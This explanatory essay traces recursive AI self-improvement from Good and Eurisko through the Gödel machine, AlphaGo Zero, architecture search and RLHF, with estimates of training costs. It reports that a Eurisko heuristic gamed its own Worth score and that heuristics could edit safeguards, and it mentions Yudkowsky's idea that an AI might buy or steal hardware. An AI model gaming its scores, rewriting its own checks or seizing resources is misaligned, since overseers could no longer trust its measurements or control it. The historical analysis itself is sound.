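# Recursive self-improvement of AI systems: what has been tried, and how training cost limits it

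## What recursive self-improvement means and what one round costs

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI systems to make better AI systems, which then help make the next ones. If each generation helps more than the last, AI progress could accelerate without more people working on it.

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design even cleverer machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the spread of the phrase, and plausibly its coinage, to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in writings from 2001 and 2008. For a long time, nobody could build such a system. In September 2026 developers were describing it as close, but according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026),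 the leading companies did not agree on what it was.

### Three meanings of one term

In a 2026 research note, METR, a research organisation that measures what advanced AI systems can do, clarified how people use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Everybody agrees that RSI involves models' capabilities feeding back into the making of better models, but people disagree about how much feedback is needed for something to count as RSI.

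Some people count any feedback in which a technology helps to build better versions of itself as recursive self-improvement (RSI). METR puts Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, in this group, along with Elon Musk and the forum LessWrong. RSI in this sense has already happened. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to the same position in 2025, when he called AI-assisted AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he said that a system updating its own code with no help would be different (Fortune, 2025). So broad a definition rules out very little. Machine tools cut the parts for better machine tools, and Cunningham and colleagues remark that a definition like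 this could cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity.

A narrower use of the term requires feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, in which the yearly percentage gain itself keeps rising. METR's example is Nathan Lambert, whose *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, sets three conditions: models must keep producing further models in a closed loop, each new model must bring a bigger improvement than the one before, and the loop must keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert thinks models are becoming central to their own development, but that friction will break these conditions, because extra agents repeat each other's work and a few people still decide who gets the computers. He calls what remains "lossy self-improvement" and expects its progress to look, in hindsight, closer to a straight line than to an exponential.

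The third use requires full autonomy. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and say that no such system exists yet. Clark's own usage varies, though. In a newsletter from the same month, June 2026, listed in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he calls this the "maximalist" version and also describes a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of the AI companies.

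AI systems can build their own successors without progress accelerating. Suppose a system working unaided builds a successor that is 10 percent better, and each later generation does the same with half the previous percentage gain. The systems never get more than about 22 percent better than the original. This would count as RSI under Favaro and Clark's definition but not under Lambert's. Progress can also accelerate while people remain involved. A company whose staff still choose every research question could speed up year after year if AI did enough of the remaining work. Good inferred an "intelligence explosion" directly from machines that design better machines, but Cunningham and colleagues object that an explosion need not follow if new ideas get harder to find or some necessary input runs short. Instead of using RSI as a technical term, they study *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning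 progress that AI systems can speed up with no growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs, and derive a formal condition for it.

The academic survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts a process as recursive only when the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes also improves. An agent that gets better at its tasks for ten generations through the same fixed update procedure would not qualify. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates "bounded self-refinement", which works against a fixed outside standard, from an open-ended kind in which the system also changes the standard. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers it classifies, from 2024 to 2026, study the bounded kind. The published record therefore contains almost no RSI under the strict academic view, although RSI is widespread under the loosest one.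 Most disputes over whether RSI has "begun" seem to be about which definition to use, not about any experiment.

### Two kinds of loop

Whatever the definition, the attempts fall into two groups that work differently and cost different amounts.

In a *self-training loop*, a model produces examples or scores, and developers train that model or its successor on them. In STaR, a standard example, the model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers, and a filter discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer. Training on the remaining attempts makes the model more likely to reason that way, and the improved model then tries the problems again.

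In a *research loop*, AI agents write the code, design the experiments or run the training that yields the next model. (An agent is a model that uses tools repeatedly, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last.) Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, is about as small as a research loop can be. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* describes a set-up in which the agent edits one file of training code, trains for five minutes per trial, and keeps the edit only if a single score improves. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, the 20 changes sped up the training of a larger but still fairly small model by 11 percent.

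As Kahn points out, the agent was tuning a different and much weaker model, so strictly speaking it did not improve itself during the two days. For the improvement to be recursive, someone would have to use such changes in training the next large model and then run the agent on that model. Karpathy expects every leading company to do this and calls it "just engineering", though his agent worked on 630 lines of code and the code that trains a frontier model is orders of magnitude longer.

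### The vocabulary of training

A modern language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights* or *parameters*. It takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Training starts from more or less random weights and adjusts them in small steps. At each step, a *training signal* determines which outputs become more likely. The signal may be example texts, preferences, scores or test results.

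*Pretraining* comes first and usually takes the most computing. The model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. *Post-training* is all the training that follows. One form, *fine-tuning*, continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Another, *reinforcement learning*, doesn't need examples to copy. A scorer rates the model's complete attempts at a task, called *rollouts*, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer can be a *verifier*, such as a test that runs the model's code, or a *reward model*, a second model trained to imitate a judge.

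A *FLOP* is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and developers give the size of a training run as a total number of FLOP. The chips used are mostly graphics processors (GPUs), so the usual unit of price is the *GPU-hour*, which is one GPU used for one hour. "Compute" refers to both this computing work and the capacity to do it.

### One round of a loop

A *round* is one full pass through the loop, which has four steps. The loop *produces* something, such as a batch of worked answers or a proposed change to the training code. It *checks* the output and discards the failures. It *trains* a model on the answers that passed, or with the changed code. Then it *evaluates* the resulting model, preferably on problems not used in training, to find out whether the round helped.

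Whether a loop counts as improvement depends on the two judging steps. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement relative to an evaluator, since "better" has no meaning without one. They rank evaluators from formal verifiers at the top down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work. In their reading of the literature, self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, and degrades where no program can.

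A round can be sped up by doing much of the work within each part in parallel. A thousand chips can generate a thousand answers at once, and checking can be divided up just as easily. For any given batch, though, the parts have to run in order, because answers must be generated before they can be filtered, and a model must be trained before it can be tested. The next round then has to wait for the new weights if it is to benefit from them.

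Training steps also have to run in order, because each one starts from the weights produced by the previous one. More chips make each step faster by splitting its tokens among them, but they cannot run step 500 before step 499. Reinforcement learning adds a further wait, since rollouts should come from a recent version of the weights, so the run alternates many times between generating rollouts and training on them. A research loop is less strictly sequential. A hundred unrelated ideas can be tested at the same time, but an idea prompted by the last trial has to wait for that trial's result.

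### The bill

The cost of training follows a simple rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 has an explanation. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, so another 4. (The rule fits models that use all their parameters on every token. Some large models use only a fraction of them each time, and for those the fraction is what counts.)

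Training a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. Suppose each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, which is lower than the figure on its data sheet because GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data. The run then takes 1.5 × 10⁸ GPU-seconds, or about 42,000 GPU-hours. A thousand GPUs finish it in 42 hours, and at $2 per GPU-hour it costs about $83,000. If each step processes 4 million tokens, the run has 250,000 sequential steps of 0.6 seconds each.

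Fine-tuning the finished model on 100 million tokens would take about four GPU-hours, or $8. That is a ten-thousandth of the cost of the original training, because the model has the same number of parameters but trains on a ten-thousandth as many tokens.

Testing 100 ideas for a better training method costs 100 times as much as the original training run if each test requires training the model again from the start.

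| Work | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 | $8 | 15 seconds, in theory |
| One full training run | 6 × 10²² | 42,000 | $83,000 | 42 hours |
| 100 ideas, each with full retraining | 6 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 million | $8.3 million | 174 days |

With 100,000 chips, all 100 tests could run at once in 42 hours for the same $8.3 million, provided the ideas are independent. If each idea builds on the result of the one before, the tests still take 174 days, unless the extra chips can also speed up each run.

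These calculations cover only the training part of a round, which may be the smaller part in a self-training loop. Generating text takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training. But if the filter keeps one token in ten, the model has to generate a billion tokens to get 100 million for training. That takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than three times as much as the fine-tuning that follows. At these prices, generating the text still costs only about $28, though probably somewhat more in practice, because chips tend to run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

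Frontier companies pay for runs thousands of times larger than the invented run. They also spend mostly on trials. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. These costs are also one reason people want RSI. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a September 2026 paper by researchers in China who hope that models able to direct their own training could help with the rising cost of developing new ones.

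### How much retraining a round needs

One full run costs as much as 10,000 rounds of fine-tuning, as the first two rows of the table show. This ratio affects the pace of a loop more than how clever its agents are. An agent that thinks of a better training method in one second instead of one week still has to wait 42 hours to see it work at full size.

Some improvements need no retraining. An agent's instructions, tools and memory, which engineers call its harness, are outside the weights, so changes to them take effect at once. Code that does the same arithmetic faster also needs no retraining. Fine-tuning does change the weights, but it can cheaply bring out or sharpen skills in an existing model. A new network design generally cannot reuse the old weights, and a new mixture of pretraining data shows its full effect only in a model trained on it, so these changes need the expensive kind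 of round.

The usual way to reduce this expense is to test ideas on a small model first. With a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens, a training run for the invented model costs a hundredth as much, about $830. Testing all 100 ideas at that size costs $83,000, and testing the best five at full size adds $417,000. The total of $500,000 is about 6 percent of the cost of full retraining for every idea. In posts quoted by Kahn, Karpathy describes the same plan for the big companies, with a swarm of agents tuning small models and promoting the most promising ideas to larger and larger scales. The published version of autoresearch runs on a single GPU, where 700 five-minute trials take 58 GPU-hours. That costs about $117 at the example's price, excluding the cost of running the agent. If an 11 percent saving carried over to the invented model's full-size training run, it would save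 about $9,000 per run.

That "if" is disputed. Karpathy's changes did carry over from one small model to a somewhat larger one, which is encouraging, but both were far smaller than frontier models. Lambert's essay on *Interconnects* raises a different doubt, that agents are good at improving a single score but people don't always find the higher-scoring model more useful. Lambert also estimates that models now use less than $1 million of computing a day to work on their own development, and thinks companies are unlikely to set aside billions of dollars' worth for AI systems to run experiments from end to end. On that view, a committee would still control the expensive rounds, and agents would run only the cheap ones.

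Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tentatively concludes that retraining would slow an acceleration in software progress without stopping it. It considers a case in which AI has already automated all of AI research and software progress would otherwise keep speeding up. In its simulations, the acceleration takes about three times as long with retraining if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Except under very extreme assumptions, the simulated acceleration lasts more than ten months with 100-day runs and more than seven with 30-day runs. Forethought presents this as a rough research note, and the calculation assumes the most disputed point, that progress would accelerate if retraining took no time.

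## Self-rewriting programs, self-play and architecture search, 1965 to 2019

### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

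Good's inference to "even better machines" is fairly strong. If people design a machine that is a better designer than they are, it can presumably improve on their best design, which is the machine itself, unless that design is already close to the best possible. The inference from there to an explosion is much weaker, because the improvements have to keep coming, faster and faster, and Good has no premise about how hard the next improvement will be to find.

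Good's premises are compatible with self-improvement that speeds up, keeps a steady pace or slows down, and the missing premise determines which happens. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a machine needs 12 months of research to double its own research speed. If each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the first three doublings take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. The whole infinite series adds up to 48 months, so on paper the machine becomes infinitely fast within four years. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, every one takes 12 months. If each takes three times as much, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down.

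Economists now express this property as an elasticity, and its numerical value for AI research is in dispute. Evidence from other industries does not favor Good's prediction. Cunningham and colleagues report that stable growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

### Eurisko, a program that edited its own rules

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built the Automated Mathematician (AM), which became his doctoral thesis in 1976. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to try a more general version of any concept with few examples. By modifying and combining concepts, AM arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication and the primes, and it proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. *Eurisko, the Computer with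 a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that after about 200 discoveries, AM's share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to below 10 percent, and it began defining such things as numbers that are both odd and even.

Lenat concluded that AM's heuristics, which he had written for sets, gave poor guidance about numbers. Adding a few new ones by hand helped slightly. Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt the program at MIT, found a more mechanical fault in the rule that took AM from sets to numbers. The rule could not work on its own results, so it fired only once. Haase argued in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that a discovery program can keep going only if each round's output can serve as the next round's input.

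Eurisko, which Lenat began in 1976, was supposed to find its own new heuristics. It stored each heuristic, like any other concept, as a record with named slots, so that heuristics could work on other heuristics. A slot called Worth held a score that went up or down with experience.

*EURISKO* (1983), Lenat's main account of the program, describes how Eurisko changed one of its heuristics. The heuristic, called H12, had succeeded many times, so Eurisko used a second heuristic to make it more general, replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version was flagged as possibly relevant much more often, but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake. It gave each rule only some chance of being followed, recorded how the rules did, and kept two of them, including one against replacing "and"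 with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

Eurisko became famous for winning at Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rules and a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and tried to turn the difference between winner and loser into a design rule. It ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons instead of one huge gun. This fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with fast ships that had no armor. According to Johnson, they told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

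The fleets were much better than the human players' fleets, which Lenat attributed to loopholes Eurisko had found. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of crewmen to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough. Lenat also read through the results about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%.

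The work took 1,300 hours of processor time on a Xerox 1100, a personal workstation. This is consistent with Johnson's figure of about 10,000 simulated battles, at just under eight minutes each. A separate project to design three-dimensional computer chips used ten times as much processor time.

### Why Eurisko stalled

Improving the heuristics was far harder than improving the fleets. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown admit that discovering new heuristics was much more difficult than they had first realised. Lenat estimated that testing a rule takes about ten times the effort of testing an ordinary concept, because one has to use the rule to produce perhaps a dozen concepts and then evaluate them. Later systems had the same problem when they evaluated a training method by the models it trains.

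In a run of about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, of which 11 were valuable heuristics and 7 were useful new types of slot. Lenat says that it spent about half its time in mathematics on useful objects and operations and about a quarter on attempts at heuristics and slots. If that split held for this run, each useful heuristic or slot took around seven hours and each other interesting concept less than an hour and a half. To get past the point where AM had stopped, Eurisko needed powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, and none of the 11 was of that kind.

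The format of the rules caused another difficulty. Early on, each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of program code, and random changes to them almost always produced useless code. Lenat spent years breaking the blocks into specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. After that, a small change usually produced a meaningful variant. But new heuristics kept requiring new types of slot, on average one for every seven heuristics Eurisko found. A program like this has to keep improving its own language as well as its rules, and people had done most of that work.

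Eurisko's heuristics could also score highly without doing useful work. One new heuristic reached nearly the maximum Worth score, and Lenat eventually found that it only added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared. Because heuristics could edit any safeguard written in ordinary Eurisko code, he had to add a small protected area that they could not change. He had also made the main control loop editable so that Eurisko could improve it, but every edit to the loop caused bugs.

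For decades other researchers could do little to check this. The code was out of public view until November 2023, when a programmer writing as White_Flame described, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, finding it among Lenat's old files in an archive of Stanford's computers. Other people witnessed the tournament wins, but most of what is known about Eurisko's share of the discovery comes from Lenat. He counts the heuristics it found but doesn't measure whether later ones came more quickly than earlier ones, which is the measurement needed to assess recursive self-improvement.

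### The Gödel machine

Eurisko kept changes that seemed to help, judged by a score that its own rules could corrupt. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist in Lugano and Munich, proposed a program at the opposite extreme, which may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One acts in the world, and it can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's complete initial code, what is known about the environment, and a formula for what counts as success. In the standard version, the formula is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

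u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each time step and T is the last step. E is the average over possible futures, given the two states. Time spent computing counts against the machine, because the axioms account for the computation it uses.

The searcher looks for a rewriting program and a proof that running it now gives a higher u than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine runs the program, which may replace the proof searcher itself. Leaving the code alone lets the search continue, so the u of that option includes the value of better rewrites the search may find later. Schmidhuber shows that the machine therefore rewrites itself only when doing so has a higher u than waiting, rather than taking the first small gain. The result is optimal only relative to the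 axioms and to what the searcher can prove.

That last condition makes the design impractical. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass up some improvements that would work. People adopt unproved improvements all the time by trying the new version and keeping it if it does better in enough tests, which weakens Schmidhuber's defence that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". Nobody can prove from axioms that a change to a neural network's training will make the network better at recognising dogs, since that depends on millions of photographs and on weights that do not exist until the training has run.

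Even when a proof exists, finding it can take too long. Searching through all proofs in order of length takes time exponential in the length of the proof sought. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tests short programs that write proofs, which can find some long proofs much sooner, and he shows that its running time grows at the best possible rate. That result ignores constant factors, which can be astronomically large. He acknowledges that a realistic machine gains nothing from improvements it cannot prove within its time and memory limits. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a code-rewriting agent from 2025, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses tests instead of proofs.

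### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, to debate the speed of self-improvement. Yudkowsky argued, mainly in the posts *Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Hard Takeoff*, that people have accumulated knowledge and tools for thousands of years, but their brains have kept the same basic design. He argued that an AI able to rewrite its own source code would remove that limit, because it would use each gain in intelligence directly to find the next one. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes Yudkowsky's "seed AI" as a catalyst for an explosion of capabilities.

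Yudkowsky addressed the step that Good had left out. He expected such a loop either to fizzle, because each improvement led to too little further improvement, or to take off very quickly. Steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he considered unlikely. In the doubling example above, only a factor of exactly 2 gives steady growth. He thought evolution gave a reason to expect takeoff, since human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and share most of their design, yet people can do vastly more. He also thought an AI could get much more hardware once it was clever enough to buy or steal it.

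The either-or argument depends on the factor staying constant. If improvements get harder at a changing rate, a system can speed up for a while, run short of some resource, and slow down again. Yudkowsky later treated the size of the returns as an open problem, in a paper that recasts the subject as "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment".

Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could bring enormous growth. Extrapolating from the earlier jumps to farming and industry, he thought the world economy might come to double in weeks or months. But he disagreed that a single project could cause this. He thought innovation comes mostly from many small advances spread across an economy, and that competitors copy or buy the good ones, so no one system would get far ahead by rewriting itself. He also doubted that a few insights about the design of minds mattered as much as Yudkowsky thought. He pointed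 to Lenat, who had moved on from Eurisko to Cyc, a project to type in common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson concluded that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little.

Eurisko is consistent with either view. On Yudkowsky's view, its self-improvement was real but too weak to sustain itself, and on Hanson's, it lacked knowledge. Later systems seem to support Hanson on the importance of content, since most of their ability comes from an enormous amount of text. However, they learn from that text with a general method, so nobody had to enter the knowledge by hand.

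Both men mostly had in mind an AI that improves by editing its code, where an edit takes effect as soon as the program restarts. They discussed hardware and the slow accumulation of knowledge, but said little about the cost of training. Most of a neural network's ability is in its weights, and nobody knows how to improve those by reading and editing them, so getting a better network requires paying for a training run.

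### AlphaGo Zero: search, imitate, repeat

The first self-training loop with both spectacular results and a fairly clear training cost was AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2017) describes how it began with random weights and the rules and learned only from games against itself. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had started from records of human games and beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

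AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes in a board position and gives two outputs. One is a list of probabilities, *p*, for each move the player might make. The other, *v*, is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts who will win. Training goes through these steps:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program explores possible continuations 1,600 times. Each time it follows promising moves down a tree of future positions until it reaches a new one, asks the network for *p* and *v* there, and uses *v* to update its opinion of the moves that led to it. Moves that keep looking good get more visits. The share of visits each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, *π*, which is usually better than the network's first guess.
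2. **Play.** The program picks a move using *π*, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The rules determine the winner, recorded as *z* = 1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.
3. **Imitate.** Training adjusts the weights so that *p* gets closer to *π* and *v* gets closer to *z*.
4. **Check.** Every thousand training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 percent, it takes over the production of games.

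In symbols, the third step reduces the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large weights

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner, and the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from the search's. The loop then repeats with the improved network inside the search. Since the search starts from better guesses, it finds better moves, and these become the next targets. In effect, the network learns to predict immediately the moves that previously took 1,600 look-aheads to find.

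Even at the end of training, AlphaGo Zero owed much of its strength to search. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a 200-point advantage means winning about three games in four. The final AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, had 3,055.

In the first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version.

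AlphaGo Zero needed one machine with four TPUs, Google's AI chips, to play matches, but training it took far more hardware. In the first run, DeepMind used 64 GPUs to adjust the weights, and generating the games took even more computing. Each move took about 0.4 seconds. Assuming about 200 moves per game, the 4.9 million games took about 4,500 machine-days, so about 1,500 machines must have been running at once to finish in three days.

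AlphaZero, the successor, used almost all of its training computation to generate games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play*, used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games and 16 second-generation TPUs to train the network. AlphaZero dropped the 400-game check and always played with the latest weights. It trained for nine hours on chess, which took 45,000 TPU-hours of game-playing, and for 13 days on Go, which took about 1.56 million.

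AlphaGo Zero's gains also slowed during its 40-day run, as Good's critics would expect. It passed the version that played Lee Sedol (rated 3,739) after three days and reached the level of AlphaGo Master (4,858) after 21. It gained about 60 Elo points a day between those two milestones, then about 17 a day over the remaining 19 days. The comparison is rough, because an Elo point may well represent more improvement at higher ratings, but nothing in the run looks like an intelligence explosion. Self-play improved the player without changing the learning method its designers had written, so it would not count as recursive under Liu and colleagues' strict definition.

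### Why it needed exact rules and a clear winner

The loop depends on the rules of Go in two places. The search has to know exactly what position follows from each move it considers, and most of the sequences it explores never happen on the board. In Go this takes a few lines of code and almost no time. If the simulated consequences were slightly wrong, the search would find moves that work only in the simulation, and the network would learn to play them. (Eurisko's 99-man ships are what happens when the simulation is exact but the game is a poor model of war.)

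The method also depends on the game's result, *z*, which the rules determine, so no judge is needed. Without *z*, the network's predictions could be checked only against each other, and a mistake about which positions are good could persist indefinitely. Self-play in a two-player game also automatically provides an opponent of the right strength, because the opponent improves as the player does.

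Few useful tasks have exact rules and quick results, as Go does. Nobody has exact rules for how a reader will respond to an essay, or how a new training method will turn out at large scale. AI research has measurable results, but each one can take days of computing, while a game of Go takes about a minute and a half. Self-play for language models has therefore concentrated on problems whose answers a program can check.

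### Neural architecture search and the price of a candidate

A loop that improves neural network designs needs that slower kind of test. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google Brain built one in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A *neural architecture* is a network's layout, including the number and size of its layers and which ones connect. Researchers normally chose the architecture through experience and trial and error.

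Zoph and Le trained a small network, the controller, to describe another network one choice at a time. The system built each described network, trained it from random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, and measured its accuracy on photographs held back from training. Reinforcement learning used that accuracy as the controller's reward, so choices that led to accurate networks became more likely.

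The search trained 12,800 candidates, with up to 800 GPUs working on different ones at once. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2018) later reported that it took 28 days. At 800 GPUs, that is 22,400 GPU-days, or about 42 GPU-hours per candidate. After some further tuning, the best design misclassified 3.65 percent of the test photographs. Its error rate was 0.09 percentage points lower than that of a comparable human-designed network, and it ran slightly faster.

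The search was impressive evidence of what automation could do, because the controller started with random choices and no knowledge of images. But it was very inefficient, since each candidate's weights were used only to measure its accuracy and then discarded. The controller learned to make better choices, but the search did not change the controller's own architecture, which Zoph and Le had designed.

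The 2018 paper reduced the problem by searching for a small building block instead of a whole network, then stacking copies of the block to make larger networks for larger images. With 500 faster GPUs, the search took four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. Researchers often search at small scale in the hope that the result will carry over. In this case it did, as the block found on CIFAR-10 also gave excellent results on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

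### Weight sharing and what it gave up

In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) introduced ENAS, a method that avoids the waste of training every candidate from random weights. ENAS treats each candidate as part of one large network, and candidates that use the same connection share its weights. A new candidate therefore starts with weights already trained in earlier ones.

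ENAS alternates between training the shared weights, using candidates the controller proposes, and training the controller with those weights fixed. To train the controller, it scores each proposed candidate on a small batch of validation images. Scoring takes a fraction of a second, whereas Zoph and Le needed a complete training run for each candidate. At the end, ENAS trains only the most promising candidate from scratch.

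| Search | Computing for the search | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | 22,400 GPU-days | 3.65% |
| Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2018 | 2,000 GPU-days | 2.65% |
| ENAS, 2018 | 0.45 GPU-days | 2.89% |

The searches used different kinds of GPU, and the two later results benefited from an extra training technique that hides patches of the images. Even so, ENAS cut the GPU time for a search by a factor of thousands, to less than half a day on a single GPU, and its accuracy was only about a quarter of a percentage point below that of the 2018 search.

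A candidate's score with shared weights may not predict how good it would be with weights of its own. The shared weights are a compromise among all the candidates that use them, and they suit some better than others. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019) by comparing how candidates ranked under shared weights with how they ranked after separate training. The correlation between the two rankings (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was about zero in a space of 32 small language networks, few enough to train every one properly, and about 0.2 in a larger space of image networks.

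Such poor rankings cast doubt on how much the controller contributed. Yu and colleagues found that the leading search methods did about as well, on average, as picking architectures at random from the same space. Li and Talwalkar similarly found in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) that random search that stopped weak candidates early did at least as well as ENAS on both of their benchmarks. Much of the quality apparently came from the people who had defined the space of possible designs, since almost anything in it was good. The original search, which used more compute, avoided this ranking problem by training each candidate separately, though it too judged them after a shortened training run.

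## Reward models trained on human and AI feedback, 2017 to 2023

AlphaGo Zero and the architecture searches could score every attempt automatically, because a game of Go has a winner and the images in CIFAR-10 are labeled. No program could score a summary, a tactful reply or a backflip in the same way. People can judge these fairly easily, but reinforcement learning may need scores for hundreds of thousands of attempts, so human judgment became the scarce input.

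A reward model is a separate neural network trained to predict people's judgments of an AI system's outputs. People judge a small sample, and the reward model then scores the rest, which takes only the computation needed to run it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the first evidence that this was practical with modern neural networks, using human feedback on less than 1 percent of what the system did. Researchers now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

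### From comparisons to a training signal

The model being trained is called the *policy*. First, the policy produces two outputs for the same task, and a person picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people gave comparisons much more consistently.

The second step fits the reward model to those choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula from 1952:

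P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for outputs A and B, exp is the exponential function, and P(A beats B) is the predicted probability that a person prefers A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73 percent chance. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, since only the difference matters, as with Elo ratings in chess.

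Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice and log is the natural logarithm. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73 and B a probability of 0.27, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B. Training shifts the two scores toward the chosen response in either case, but the shift is larger when the person chose B.

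The third step trains the policy by reinforcement learning. It maximizes the average, over many prompts and outputs, of

r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's output, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that output. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the log term is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from outputs like the starting model's, and its scores become less reliable further away.

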